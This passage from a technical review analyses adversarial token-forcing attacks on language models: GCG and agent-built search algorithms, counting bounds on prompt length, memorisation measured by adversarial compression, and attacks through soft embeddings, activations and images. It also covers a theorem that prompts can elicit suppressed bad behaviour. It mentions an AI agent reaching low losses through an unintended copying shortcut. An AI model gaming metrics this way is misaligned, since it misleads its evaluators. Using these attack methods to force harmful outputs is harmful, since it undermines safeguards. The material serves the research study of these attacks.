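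The agents needed the earlier methods as a starting point. When the researchers gave Claude only GCG and internet access, its lowest training loss was 2.12. Under the same conditions, GPT-5.5 reached 6.03, compared with 1.06 when it had the whole collection. The researchers found little fundamentally new in the agents' algorithms, and most of the gain came from recombining and adjusting existing ones.

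GCG's earlier failures on Qwen occurred because it did not find low-loss prompts that existed. With the same prompt length and the same amount of computation, Claude's best algorithm reached a loss of less than 0.3 on the same model, compared with 7.6 for GCG. It would therefore be premature to conclude from the remaining high losses that Llama-2 or Gemma-7B can't produce such strings.

### Copying the target

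GPT-5.5 found the copying shortcut within eight attempts. It noticed that the prompt had room for 15 tokens and the target needed only ten, so a search could start with the whole target in the prompt and use the other five tokens to get the model to repeat it. The researchers knew the task could be solved this way, but no other agent tried it. They considered the shortcut valid but unintended, since it produced low losses without a better search algorithm, and told GPT-5.5 not to use it.

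The shortcut had the lowest loss on Qwen, 0.04 per token on held-out targets. As explained earlier, this is evidence about copying, not about the power of gradient-based search. It is still a useful benchmark, because a 15-token prompt with a loss close to zero evidently exists for most random targets on Qwen. Any search that ends with a higher loss has missed such a prompt, just as ARCA and GBDA missed the solutions that brute force had found on GPT-2 in the known-solution test by Carlini and colleagues.

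*Claudini* gives no results for the shortcut on the other four models, so the same argument is weaker for them. A model could be worse at copying random tokens, or it could put other words before the copy, as Llama-2-7B-Chat may have done when Cherepanova and Zou asked it to repeat sentences. Running the copying prompt on Llama-2-7B would take little compute and would help show whether the losses above 3 on that model are due to the search.

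The other algorithms may have relied on copying too. A search that starts from random tokens can still find that putting a target token in the prompt makes the model more likely to write it, and the gradient may even point towards such swaps. *Claudini* doesn't report how many target tokens appeared in the prompts its algorithms found for random strings. If Claude's algorithm put most of the ten target tokens in the prompt and used the rest of the prompt to trigger repetition, it reached its loss of 0.26 by finding the copying shortcut on its own.

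Banning the target's tokens from the prompt would test whether the attack relies on copying. The ban would remove only ten of the 152,000 options at each position, so it would hardly restrict a search that doesn't depend on copying. If the loss stayed near 0.26, the attack would have forced random tokens without literal repetition. If the loss rose to several nats per token, most of the apparent success on random strings would have come from the model's ability to copy.

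## How long a prompt an unlikely string needs

*Claudini* gave its attacks a 15-token prompt to force a target of ten random tokens. With only eight prompt tokens, every attack would have failed on nearly every target, however good its search, because there are far fewer eight-token prompts than ten-token strings.

### The counting bound

Keep everything in the prompt fixed except the L attack tokens. The attacker then has V^L prompts to choose from. Under greedy decoding each prompt has one output, so the first T tokens of the model's replies can form at most V^L different strings, out of the V^T strings of that length. The share of strings that at least one prompt reaches is therefore at most

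$$\frac{V^L}{V^T} = V^{L-T}$$

Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. With L = 8 and T = 10, the share is at most one in 32,000², or about one in a billion. With L = 9, the bound is one in 32,000. At L = 10 it reaches one and rules out no targets, and at L = 15 there are about 3 × 10²² prompts for every target. Allowing shorter prompts barely changes the bound, because there are only about a 32,000th as many prompts of fewer than L tokens as there are of exactly L.

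Some strings may be unreachable even when the bound excludes none. Many prompts lead to the same output, and a chat model probably answers much gibberish with the same few polite replies. Even if each prompt led to a string picked at random, prompts with ten attack tokens would miss about 37 percent of the ten-token strings, although prompts with eleven would miss practically none. The searches in *Claudini* that failed on Llama-2 with 15 tokens did not fail for lack of possible prompts.

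Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove a version of the bound for prompts whose length is at most a fixed fraction of the target's. Suppose that fraction is 0.8 and an attack succeeds if the model gives the target a probability of at least 37 percent (a total surprisal of at most 1 nat). Then, for any model and every target length above five tokens, there is at least one string for which no allowed prompt succeeds.

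### What the count assumes

The bound assumes a fixed context, a target at the start of the reply, and greedy decoding. Relaxing the first two assumptions changes little. An attacker who could also choose among 1,000 system prompts would have 1,000 times as many prompts, a smaller increase than one more attack token would give. If the target may appear anywhere in the reply, as in Cherepanova and Zou's test, the bound loosens by about the same factor, because a reply of 1,000 tokens contains at most 991 strings of ten tokens.

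Limiting which tokens the attacker may use raises the minimum prompt length. If only 1,000 of the 32,000 tokens are allowed, 15 attack tokens give 10⁴⁵ possible prompts, slightly fewer than the number of ten-token strings from the full vocabulary. An attack that uses only Chinese characters, like the one by Geiping and colleagues, therefore needs more tokens than an unrestricted attack for the same random target, even if the search is perfect.

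Sampling seems to break the argument, since a prompt no longer has a single output. But the probabilities of all strings of length T add up to one, so at most 1/p of them can have probability p or more after a given prompt. The share of strings that some prompt produces with at least that probability is then at most

$$\frac{V^{L-T}}{p}$$

Cooper and colleagues take 100,000 samples as a realistic budget for extracting text from a model. To have a 95 percent chance of producing a string at least once in that many attempts, the attacker needs a p of about 3 in 100,000. That makes 1/p about 33,000, which is close to the size of the vocabulary, so in the count, 100,000 attempts are equivalent to roughly one extra attack token.

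Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, add that if no prompt produces a string under greedy decoding, then no prompt can give it a probability above one half under sampling. After any prompt, there is at least one position where another token is at least as probable as the target token. The target token's probability there is therefore at most one half, and the whole string cannot be more probable than that token.

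The count also assumes that the attacker chooses tokens. Someone who could set the model's internal activations directly would have far more options at each position, so the number of prompt positions needed per output token would differ.

### Why ordinary text can need fewer tokens

The bound limits the share of all strings that prompts of a given length can produce. Almost all strings are gibberish, and English sentences are too rare among them for the bound to constrain them much. Each token in the 16-token sentence from earlier had a probability of 0.2. In any one context, at most 5¹⁶ strings, or about 150 billion, can be that probable. There are 33 trillion three-token prompts, so counting alone doesn't rule out a separate three-token prompt for each of these strings. Most random 16-token strings need a prompt of about 16 tokens.

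Whether a short prompt can make a model produce such sentences depends on the model's training. The prompt only has to supply what the model can't predict, so for a text the model has memorised, it may only need to identify the text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) treats exact memorisation as lossless compression, in which the model preserves particular training text word for word. The bound therefore doesn't apply in practice to a memorised quotation, because it is one of the few strings the model has learned to compress.

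Yu and colleagues prove that if the prompt's length grows more slowly than the target's, for instance as its square root, then no prompt can change the average surprisal per token of a long enough target by more than a tiny amount. This is because the prompt makes up a shrinking part of what the model attends to as the target grows. A short prompt can therefore elicit a very long target only if the target's earlier words make the rest likely. The theorem doesn't give the length at which this effect becomes important in real models, but it fits Cherepanova and Zou's suggestion that gibberish prompts mainly influence the first few tokens.

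### The adversarial compression ratio

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues use this idea to measure memorisation in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*. Their adversarial compression ratio is T/L*, where T is the length of the target string and L* is the length of the shortest prompt that produces it under greedy decoding. They count a string as memorised if its ratio is above one.

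Nobody can try every prompt, so they estimate L* by running GCG at different lengths:

1. Start with five random tokens and run GCG for at most 200 steps, stopping as soon as the prompt works.
2. After a success, start again from random tokens with a prompt one token shorter.
3. After a failure, start again with five more tokens and 20 percent more steps.
4. Stop when the next length to try is no longer than one that failed or no shorter than one that worked, and keep the shortest prompt found.

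Suppose the target has 18 tokens. GCG fails with five attack tokens, succeeds with ten and then with nine, and fails with eight. The search ends there, and the ratio of target length to prompt length is 18/9 = 2. If GCG missed a working eight-token prompt, the true ratio is at least 2.25. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds only an upper limit on the length of the shortest prompt. For models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, a search took from a few minutes to about ten hours on one graphics card.

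They tested the ratio on the Pythia models, whose training data is public. The table gives results for the version with 1.4 billion parameters.

| Target text | Average ratio | Share with a ratio above one |
|---|---|---|
| Famous quotations | 1.17 | 47 percent |
| The same quotations, paraphrased by ChatGPT | 0.68 | 11 percent |
| Wikipedia sentences from the training data | between quotations and news | some |
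| News sentences published after training | at most 1 | none |
| Random tokens, 3 to 17 per string | at most 1 | none |

The Wikipedia sentences that counted as memorised, such as a stock description of a historic apartment building, appear many times on the internet. The drop from quotations to paraphrases suggests that the ratio depends mainly on a text's exact wording, not on the idea it expresses.

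Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that their method is robust against false positives, because it never compressed the news sentences or random strings, which came from outside the training data. The random strings are no evidence for this. By the counting bound, at most about one random string in V has a prompt shorter than itself. They tested 100 random strings, so with a vocabulary of tens of thousands, the chance that any of them had a shorter prompt was well under 1 percent, for any model and any search. The news sentences do test the claim, because the counting bound doesn't rule out short prompts for them.

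The paraphrases are evidence against the conclusion. ChatGPT wrote them for the experiment, so most were presumably absent from Pythia's training data, yet 11 percent had a ratio above one. Some of these may be close enough to the original wording that the model could have used its memory of the quotation. Any others are false positives.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also write that GCG can elicit any output, including random strings, if the prompt can be at least as long as the target. GCG's results in *Claudini* are weaker than this claim suggests, but Schwarzschild and colleagues' search could keep adding tokens after a failure, and their model, Pythia, has had no chat training, which may make it easier to force.

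### A ratio above one without memorisation

Cooper and colleagues compressed the Gretzky and Brunson sentences on Llama 2 13B. They found a 14-token prompt for the 17-token Gretzky sentence, a ratio of 1.21, and a 22-token prompt for the 23-token Brunson sentence, a ratio of 1.05. Both ratios are above the threshold of one, so both sentences count as memorised, although the model can't have seen the Brunson sentence.

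The Brunson prompt contains most of the sentence's content words, including "worst", "possible" and "scenario", out of order and mixed with unrelated fragments. A prompt can thus hold much of a text and still score above one, because the model, trained on English, can put the words in order and add some of the small words between them. This works only for structured text, not for random strings.

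The Gretzky prompt reuses none of the quotation's content words, so shared wording can't explain both results. But partial copying also appears in an example from Schwarzschild and colleagues, where a four-token prompt for Hamlet's most famous line includes the line's opening words.

Cooper and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, a penalty for overlap:

$$\text{penalised ratio} = \frac{T}{L^* + \lambda o}$$

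Here o is the number of target tokens the prompt reuses, and λ is the penalty for each. With λ = 1, two reused tokens are enough to lower the Brunson sentence to 23/24, or 0.96, while the Gretzky quotation stays at 1.21. Like a ban on shared tokens, the penalty would miss disguised copies.

Cooper and colleagues also found a problem in the released code. It accepts a prompt if every target token is the most probable one when the model processes the prompt and the whole target in a single pass. In exact arithmetic this is the same as greedy decoding, but generation proceeds token by token and rounds slightly differently. Because the search stops at the first match, the target token is often only slightly more probable than the next candidate, and a rounding difference can change which one is chosen. In 11 of 16 runs, with eight targets on each of two Llama 2 models, a prompt the code accepted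 failed to produce the target. They don't claim that this affected the published ratios.

Their own experiment therefore used a different test, under which a prompt succeeded if the target's tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.9. They describe this as a high probability of reproducing the target under sampling. That is true of single tokens, but at the threshold the whole 23-token Brunson sentence has a probability of only 0.9²³, or 9 percent. Greedy decoding probably produces the sentence at such a low average loss, but the test doesn't guarantee it, because up to three of the tokens might not be the model's top choice. The ratio of 1.05 is therefore not quite a counterexample to the original definition, which requires exact greedy output.

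A stricter threshold is another way to deal with such a narrow success. When Schwarzschild and colleagues set the threshold at the ratio achieved by SMAZ, a compression program for short strings, far fewer of their samples counted as memorised. That threshold would probably exclude the Brunson sentence and perhaps the Gretzky quotation.

The broader objection concerns the choice of controls. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran their checks only on Pythia, but they also drew conclusions about Llama-2-7B-Chat and Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model. A news sentence is also a poor match for a quotation, which is usually short and well phrased. Cooper and colleagues turn their demand for comparable controls into a statistical test. If N matched texts go through the same search on the same model, the candidate's p-value is

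$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls with a ratio at least as high}}{N + 1}$$

With 99 recent quotations as controls and a permitted false-positive rate of 1 percent, an old quotation would count as memorised only if its ratio exceeded those of all 99 controls. The Gretzky quotation has a higher ratio than the Brunson quotation, but with only that one control, the formula gives a p-value of 0.5, which is very little evidence of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues don't deny that the model may have memorised the Gretzky quotation.

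Other experiments by Cooper and colleagues suggest that short targets especially need such controls. They gave OLMo 2 32B, an open model, the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it continued them word for word. It reproduced the next ten tokens for 7.54 percent of passages from its training data and, by their test, 1.84 percent of unseen passages. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 percent. The quotations in the compression experiments are closer to ten tokens long than to 50. When they asked the chat version of the model to repeat 50 tokens, it reproduced 70.1 percent of the passages it had trained on and 70.6 percent of those it had not, so copying gives no information about memorisation.

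### Separating the string, the model and the search

Finding a prompt that produces a given string proves that the string is reachable with that many tokens, but proving that no shorter prompt works is usually infeasible. Trying all 32,000 one-token prompts is easy, and trying the billion two-token prompts may be feasible, but there are 33 trillion three-token prompts. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a working prompt of limited length exists is NP-complete, even for a single target under greedy decoding, so probably no efficient method works in every case. But their proof uses transformers specially constructed to encode logic puzzles, so it doesn't show that the problem is this hard for a model such as Llama-2.

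Comparisons between models are more informative when they use the same strings and search. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the share of compressible quotations rose with model size across four Pythia models ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They also trained Phi-1.5 on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, then trained it further to forget 5 percent of them. After 16 steps, the model could no longer complete any of those answers exactly, but a considerable share still had ratios above one. The model had probably kept some information about them, although the search might also have compressed unseen answers of the same form.

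Such comparisons also require prompts with the same fixed text. In a test on five famous quotations with Llama-2-7B-Chat, Schwarzschild and colleagues kept a request for a famous quote in the prompt and counted only the optimised tokens. One quotation needed only two. They report an average ratio of 6.54 when a system prompt told the model to withhold quotations and 4.74 without that instruction, but they also say the instruction made compression harder, so they have probably swapped the two figures. Neither ratio can be compared with Pythia's 1.17, because the fixed request helped elicit the quotations but its tokens weren't counted.

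Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced GCG with a random search that uses no gradients. It performed slightly worse, but the four main kinds of text showed the same pattern, so the pattern isn't specific to GCG. The absolute prompt lengths do depend on the search. The best algorithms in *Claudini*, which did far better than GCG on random strings for some models, would probably find shorter prompts for English sentences. Counting doesn't rule out a three-token prompt for a 16-token sentence, so better searches could push more and more unseen sentences above a ratio of one. A fixed threshold would then count them as memorised even though the model hadn't changed, whereas the ratios of matched controls would rise along with those of the candidates.

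## Attacks on embeddings, activations and images

When a search finds no text prompt that makes a model output a random string, the model may be unable to output that string, or the search may have failed because it could only choose among whole tokens. Experimenters can distinguish these explanations by removing the restriction to tokens, since anyone who runs the model can replace a token's embedding, a list of d numbers, with any other d numbers. Every text prompt is also a list of embeddings, so if no choice of numbers could force the string, no text could either.

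### Random tokens from perturbed activations

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, attacked eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. He drew a context and a target string of *t* tokens at random from the vocabulary. He searched for numbers to add to the activations of the first *a* context tokens so that greedy decoding would continue the context with the target. Activations can come from any stage of a model's computation, but in his main experiments they were the token embeddings. He did not limit the size of the change, so the attacker could in effect choose the first *a* embeddings freely, which makes them a soft prompt. Each search took 300 steps of gradient descent on the token-forcing loss.

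The longest target that the attack could force half the time, t_max, grew in proportion to a. Fort calls the slope κ the attack multiplier. It is the number of target tokens that each attacked token controls. He also weakened the attack in two ways, by letting it change only a fraction f of the numbers in each activation, and by making a single perturbation force n different targets after n different contexts. The results fit one formula:

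$$t_{\max} = \kappa \, \frac{f a}{n}$$

For Pythia-1.4B, κ is about 128, so one attacked token controls about 128 target tokens. If the attacker can change only a quarter of the numbers and the same change has to work in two contexts, the formula gives 16 target tokens in each context.

| Model | Numbers per activation (d) | Attack multiplier (κ) | Input bits per output bit (χ) |
|---|---|---|---|
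| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |

The last column compares how much the attacker controls with how much the attack determines. Each number in an activation has 16 bits, and picking one token out of V takes log₂ V bits, so

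$$\chi = \frac{16\,d}{\kappa \log_2 V}$$

On Pythia-70M, the attacker controls 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits and determines 24.2 tokens of 15.6 bits each, or 378 bits, which gives a ratio χ of 21.7. Fort expected χ to be about the same for all models, which would make the multiplier κ proportional to the activation size d. Within the Pythia family, χ stays between 15 and 25 while the parameter count grows fortyfold. But Pythia-1.4B, Phi-1.5 and Phi-1 all have activations of 2,048 numbers, and their multipliers are 128, 78 and 43. Pythia-2.8B has larger activations than Pythia-1.4B but a smaller multiplier. Activation size evidently matters, but so does something else about the models, perhaps their training.

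It is also unclear how exact the control is. Fort defines success as greedy decoding producing the complete target, but his plots show the fraction of target tokens that were correct. If he computed κ from those fractions, a multiplier of 128 means that about half the tokens of a 128-token target were correct, and the longest strings the attack forced exactly were shorter than 128 tokens.

The attacked activations don't have to be next to the output. On Pythia-70M, Fort put random tokens between the attack and the target, and each attacked token controlled the same number of target tokens for gaps of up to about 100 tokens. With a gap of about 2,000 tokens, it still controlled about eight.

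### The same test with text tokens

For comparison, Fort attacked Pythia-70M by replacing tokens at the start of random 40-token contexts. At each position in turn, he tried every token in the vocabulary and kept the best. To succeed half the time, the attack needed 11.7 tokens for a one-token target, 16.7 for two tokens and 33.4 for four. The multiplier is therefore about 0.12, or roughly eight attack tokens for each target token they control. The same model's multiplier for activations is 24.2, about 200 times as high.

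The figure for one-token targets is close to the 46 percent of random tokens that Bhargava and colleagues forced Falcon-7b to output with prompts of at most ten tokens.

Fort argues that the attacker's amount of control explains most of the gap. A token offers 15.6 bits of choice and an activation 8,192, so he predicted that the text multiplier would be about 0.002 times the activation multiplier. The measured ratio was 0.005. Text was more efficient per bit, taking 8.3 bits of tokens to determine one bit of output, compared with 21.7 bits of activations. Fort considers the prediction close for such a simple theory, and takes it as support for the idea that attacks work when the attacker's input has enough dimensions compared with the output.

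Both sides of this comparison are uncertain. The text search is exhaustive at each position, and with 12 attack tokens it tests about 600,000 prompts, more than twice as many as a full GCG run. But it never returns to a position it has filled, so it can't adjust an early token to suit a later one. The best search in *Claudini* came close to forcing ten random tokens with 15 attack tokens on Qwen-2.5-7B, a multiplier of around 0.67. If a search that good existed for Pythia-70M, text would need only 1.5 bits per output bit, and the two kinds of attack would no longer look similar. (For random targets the counting bound keeps the text multiplier from rising much above one.)

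Fort notes that the last few bits of each activation value probably don't affect the model's output. If only four of the 16 bits mattered, χ for activations on Pythia-70M would be 5.4 instead of 21.7. The factor of 200 between the multipliers was measured, but the agreement in bits depends on how the bits are counted.

### Hundreds of tokens from one vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much text a single soft-prompt vector can make a model reproduce. They put one vector in front of a text, kept the model's weights fixed, and adjusted the vector for up to 5,000 steps to make the text as likely as possible. They then looked for the longest texts on which the model predicted at least 99 percent of the tokens correctly.

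| Model | Old books | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 |

The table gives lengths in tokens. Fan fiction published after the models' training gave the same lengths as the old books, except on Pythia-1.4B, where it reached 192, so memorisation can't explain the results. The models could also be made to output the random texts, though at about half the length on the largest model.

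The results can be compared directly for the four Pythia models tested in both papers. Kuratov and colleagues reached 65, 72, 139 and 141 tokens of random words, while Fort's multipliers for random tokens were 36, 70, 128 and 105. The similar sizes make it less likely that Fort's figures depend much on a loose definition of success, although Kuratov and colleagues trained their vectors for far longer.

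Total surprisal limits how long a text the vector can reproduce. When a text was too long to reproduce, the vector still lowered its surprisal, by nearly the same amount for every text on a given model. The model perfectly reproduced texts whose surprisal was below that amount. On Llama-3.1-8B the reduction averaged 4,866 bits for old books, 4,769 for fan fiction and 4,541 for random words. The Pythia models were an exception, since their vectors removed noticeably more surprisal from random words than from books. Random words have a higher surprisal per token, so the vector can reproduce fewer of them. These results support the earlier claim that an attacker's difficulty depends on the target's total surprisal.

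By the same rule, one vector can produce fewer than 792 tokens if they are chosen uniformly at random. Kuratov and colleagues drew whole words from a list of 100,000. Rare words usually take several tokens, and the later ones are easier to predict, which they acknowledge may slightly inflate the capacity. A token drawn uniformly from Llama 3's vocabulary has an average surprisal of at least 17 bits, so a capacity of 4,541 bits would cover at most about 270 of them. If the capacity figures are in nats, the unit that training software usually reports, the limit is about 390. Both limits are far above the ten random tokens that text attacks have struggled to produce.

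Kuratov and colleagues checked each prediction with the correct earlier tokens in place. At 99 percent accuracy, a 1,568-token text can contain 15 errors, and when the model generates from its own output, the first error could cause more. Sastre and Rosá (2025), in *Memory Tokens*, applied a stricter test, training one embedding per text and stopping only when the model reproduced the whole text exactly. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on all 60 texts in three sets, whose average lengths were 23, 213 and 237 tokens. Some of the texts contained YouTube links, whose identifiers a model can't guess, but the rest was ordinary English or Spanish.

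Smaller models often failed this test. Llama 3.2 1B reproduced only one of the 20 English texts in the 213-token set, although Kuratov and colleagues had reached 512 tokens on the same model. The exact-match criterion may explain part of the difference, but Sastre and Rosá's average accuracy on that set was also only 60 percent. They used much larger learning steps, and at most 3,000 of them, so their search probably missed vectors that would have worked.

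The number of tokens a model can be made to reproduce grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Sixteen vectors made Llama-3.2-1B reproduce 7,168 tokens of a book. The method also works on Mamba-1.4B, which isn't a transformer. One vector made it reproduce 512 tokens of natural text or 288 tokens of random words.

Even a single vector is a large input. For Llama-3.1-8B, its 4,096 numbers take up 65,536 bits, enough in principle to specify about 3,860 tokens, and Kuratov and colleagues calculate that the vector needs more storage than the text it reproduces. They also report that the 8B model uses more of its vector's capacity than the 3B model, but they assume that both vectors have 4,096 numbers, while Sastre and Rosá list 3,072 for the 3B model. With that figure, all three Llama 3 models use 15 to 16 percent of their theoretical capacity on random words. This fits Fort's idea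 that control is proportional to d better than his own results do.

In these experiments the model reads its own output as it generates, so earlier words can help it predict later ones. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, removed that help by producing every token in a single forward pass. They trained two vectors and repeated the second to fill the input. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B produced up to 724 tokens of natural text and 512 tokens of random words. Compared with ordinary generation, it usually lost about half the capacity, measured as surprisal, on natural text but hardly any on random words, where earlier words don't help prediction.

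### Images as an input

Ordinary users can't send embeddings to a chatbot, but many chatbots accept images. In a vision-language model, an encoder turns the image into vectors, which the language model processes alongside the text embeddings. These vectors need not match the embedding of any token. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so images are discrete, as text is. But the steps between values are so small that an attacker can optimise the pixels as if they were continuous, then round them with little effect on the attack.

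In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) optimised images to make a LLaVA model built on Llama-2-13B-Chat write one fixed sentence telling the user to download a guide from a particular website. Each image had to produce this sentence whatever the user asked. They trained the images on 52,000 instructions, tested them on 1,000 others, and counted only exact matches as successes.

| Largest change to any colour value | Exact matches (percent) |
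|---|---|
| 1/255 or 2/255 | 0 |
| 4/255 | 94 |
| 8/255 or 16/255 | 99 |
| 32/255 | 100 |

A change of 4/255 in a pixel's value is barely visible. When the attackers could alter only a fixed square of the image, the attack succeeded 95 percent of the time with a square covering 7 percent of the pixels, but never with a smaller square of 40 by 40 pixels.

The sharp rise between 2/255 and 4/255 is hard to explain by the number of bits the attacker controls. The image has about 150,000 colour values. If each can move by up to two steps in either direction, the attacker controls roughly 350,000 bits, while a sentence of around 15 tokens needs a few hundred at most. The attack at 2/255 must therefore have failed because such small changes can't move the encoder's output far enough, or because the search didn't find the right ones.

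Bailey and colleagues also ran GCG on the same model with 32 attack tokens and no image. GCG made the model produce the exact sentence only 13.5 percent of the time. It succeeded on 82 percent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 92 percent for image attacks at 8/255.

The 13.5 percent figure probably understates how well text attacks work. Most replies to GCG's prompts contained the target sentence followed by other words, which would have counted as success in Cherepanova and Zou's test. The text attack may also have had too few tokens for a fair comparison. Bailey and colleagues say they chose 32 because LLaVA turns an image into that many tokens, but its encoder divides an image of this size into 256 patches. If LLaVA passes on one vector per patch, as it normally does, the text attack had an eighth as many positions as the image attack.

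An image optimised on LLaVA never worked on BLIP-2, another vision-language model, and an image optimised on BLIP-2 never worked on LLaVA. An image optimised on two models together worked on them 99.8 and 80.6 percent of the time, but never on BLIP-2.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, tested newer models, including Qwen2-VL, Phi3 and DeepSeek-VL. They report an average success rate of about 90 percent across combinations of ten images, ten target outputs and five user prompts. A GPT-4o judge decided whether the target had influenced each reply, a looser test than an exact match. Longer targets were harder to force. Plain projected gradient descent failed in their tests on LLaVA, where Bailey and colleagues had used it successfully, so Wang and colleagues switched to an optimiser with momentum and a smoother way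 of keeping the changes small.

They also tried to stop models from describing paintings, by optimising each of 874 Van Gogh pictures towards a string of random tokens. With changes of at most 4/255, the attack succeeded on 78 to 90 percent of the pictures, depending on the model, and at 16/255 on 93 to 99 percent. However, the judge counted any reply that was irrelevant to the prompt as a success, even if it shared no token with the target, so these rates don't measure how often the models wrote the chosen strings.

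Work on even newer models has used only ordinary text as targets. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) attacks Qwen3-VL-8B with changes of at most 4/255, and its target texts are category labels such as "dog".

### Whether text could do the same

The table puts the main results next to the strongest text attack on random tokens.

| Experiment | Input | Target | Input budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
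| *Claudini*, Qwen-2.5-7B | Text | 10 random tokens | 15 tokens | Loss of 0.26 per token, no exact-match rate |
| Fort, Pythia-70M | Text | 1 random token | 12 tokens | 50 percent |
| Fort, Pythia-1.4B | Activations | 128 random tokens | 1 vector of 2,048 numbers | 50 percent |
| Kuratov and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Embedding | 792 tokens of random words | 1 vector of 4,096 numbers | 99 percent of tokens correct |
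| Sastre and Rosá, Llama 3.1 8B | Embedding | Natural texts, 23 to 237 tokens on average | 1 vector of 4,096 numbers | 60 of 60 exact |
| Bailey and colleagues, LLaVA-13B | Image | 1 English sentence | Changes of up to 4/255 | 94 percent exact |
| Wang and colleagues, four models | Image | Random tokens | Changes of up to 4/255 | 78 to 90 percent irrelevant replies, no exact-match rate |

The results for activations and embeddings show that a model with unchanged weights can write long runs of tokens that no natural context would make likely. This is good evidence that the network itself doesn't prevent such outputs. The model can't be literally copying the target, because a single vector, unlike a 15-token prompt, has no room for the target's tokens side by side. The evidence is strongest for pretrained models of up to 8 billion parameters. None of these experiments measured how often a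 chat model writes an exact string of random tokens when the attacker controls its embeddings or an image.

Successful attacks with trained vectors don't show that any text prompt has the same effect. Llama 3's vocabulary contains 128,256 tokens, so each token in a text prompt corresponds to one of only 128,256 points in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the trained vectors need not lie near any of them. By the counting bound, a text prompt that produces a typical string of 270 uniformly drawn tokens would have to be about 270 tokens long, so rounding a trained vector to the nearest token can't preserve its effect in general. Success with a vector gives no information about whether a text prompt of the necessary length exists, although failure would have suggested that text must fail too.

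The comparison also mixes two advantages of continuous inputs, which let gradient descent move smoothly towards the target and give the attacker far more bits. Fort's results allow a rough separation of the two. On Pythia-1.4B, controlling one target token takes about 16 numbers, or 256 bits. If an attacker using continuous inputs had only the 234 bits that 15 text tokens provide, they could change about 15 numbers and should expect to control about one random token. The best text attacks come close to controlling ten, though on a different model and possibly by copying. Much of the advantage of continuous inputs therefore seems to come from their size, and not only from the absence of discrete tokens.

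## Outputs that no prompt can produce

The counting bound implies that most long strings have no short prompt that produces them. But it doesn't limit an attacker who can use a prompt as long as the target requires, and it doesn't identify any particular string that a model can't produce. Several researchers have looked for stronger results by analyzing the models mathematically. Some of their theorems show that every output of a certain kind has an input that produces it, while others show that no input produces certain outputs. Each theorem's assumptions determine whether it applies to text prompts and random-token targets.

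### Behaviours with a small probability

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that if a model has any non-zero probability of showing a behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. At first sight, this seems to mean that every string has a prompt that will produce it, because a softmax (the formula that turns raw scores into probabilities) gives every string a non-zero probability.

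But a string's non-zero probability doesn't guarantee that a prompt can force the model to produce it. A model could ignore its prompt and draw every sentence from the same fixed distribution. Every string would be possible, but no prompt would make any of them more likely, and greedy decoding would always give the same output. The theorem makes two further assumptions that exclude this model.

Wolf and colleagues give each sentence a score from −1 for very bad behaviour to 1 for very good, and measure a model's behaviour after a prompt by the average score of its next sentence. They then write the model's distribution over whole texts as a mixture of two components:

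$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Here P₋ is the badly behaved component and α is its weight before any prompt. If the training data came from rude and polite websites, for instance, P₋ might describe the rude ones. The theorem assumes that P₋ has an average score of at most some negative number γ after every possible prompt. It also assumes that the components stay distinguishable. However many sentences P₋ has already written, its next sentence must on average be more probable under P₋ than under P₊, by a log ratio of more than β. Under these assumptions there is a prompt of

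$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences that brings the model's average score below γ + ε.

The proof uses Bayes' rule. A prompt s changes the odds between the components to

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

and each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies these odds by about e^β. Suppose that α is e^−18, or 15 in a billion, and β is 5. After three such sentences the logarithm of the odds has risen from −18 to −3, and P₋ has a weight of about 5 percent. After four it is 2, and the weight is 88 percent. Because α enters through its logarithm, making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only about 1.4 sentences to the prompt.

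Nobody can extract the components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a stand-in, a copy of Llama-2-13B-Chat that they fine-tuned to be disagreeable. They sampled text from the copy and gave it to the original model as a prompt. The original became more like the copy as the prompt got longer. It lost its good behaviour after roughly three sentences, close to what the theory predicted. A system prompt with instructions to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. For Llama models, they estimated log 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With ε at 0.1, these ranges imply prompts of one to seven sentences.

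This helps an attacker who wants suppressed output, since the pretraining data contain many examples of bad behaviour. But the theorem guarantees only that the attacker can get some bad sentence, not a particular one.

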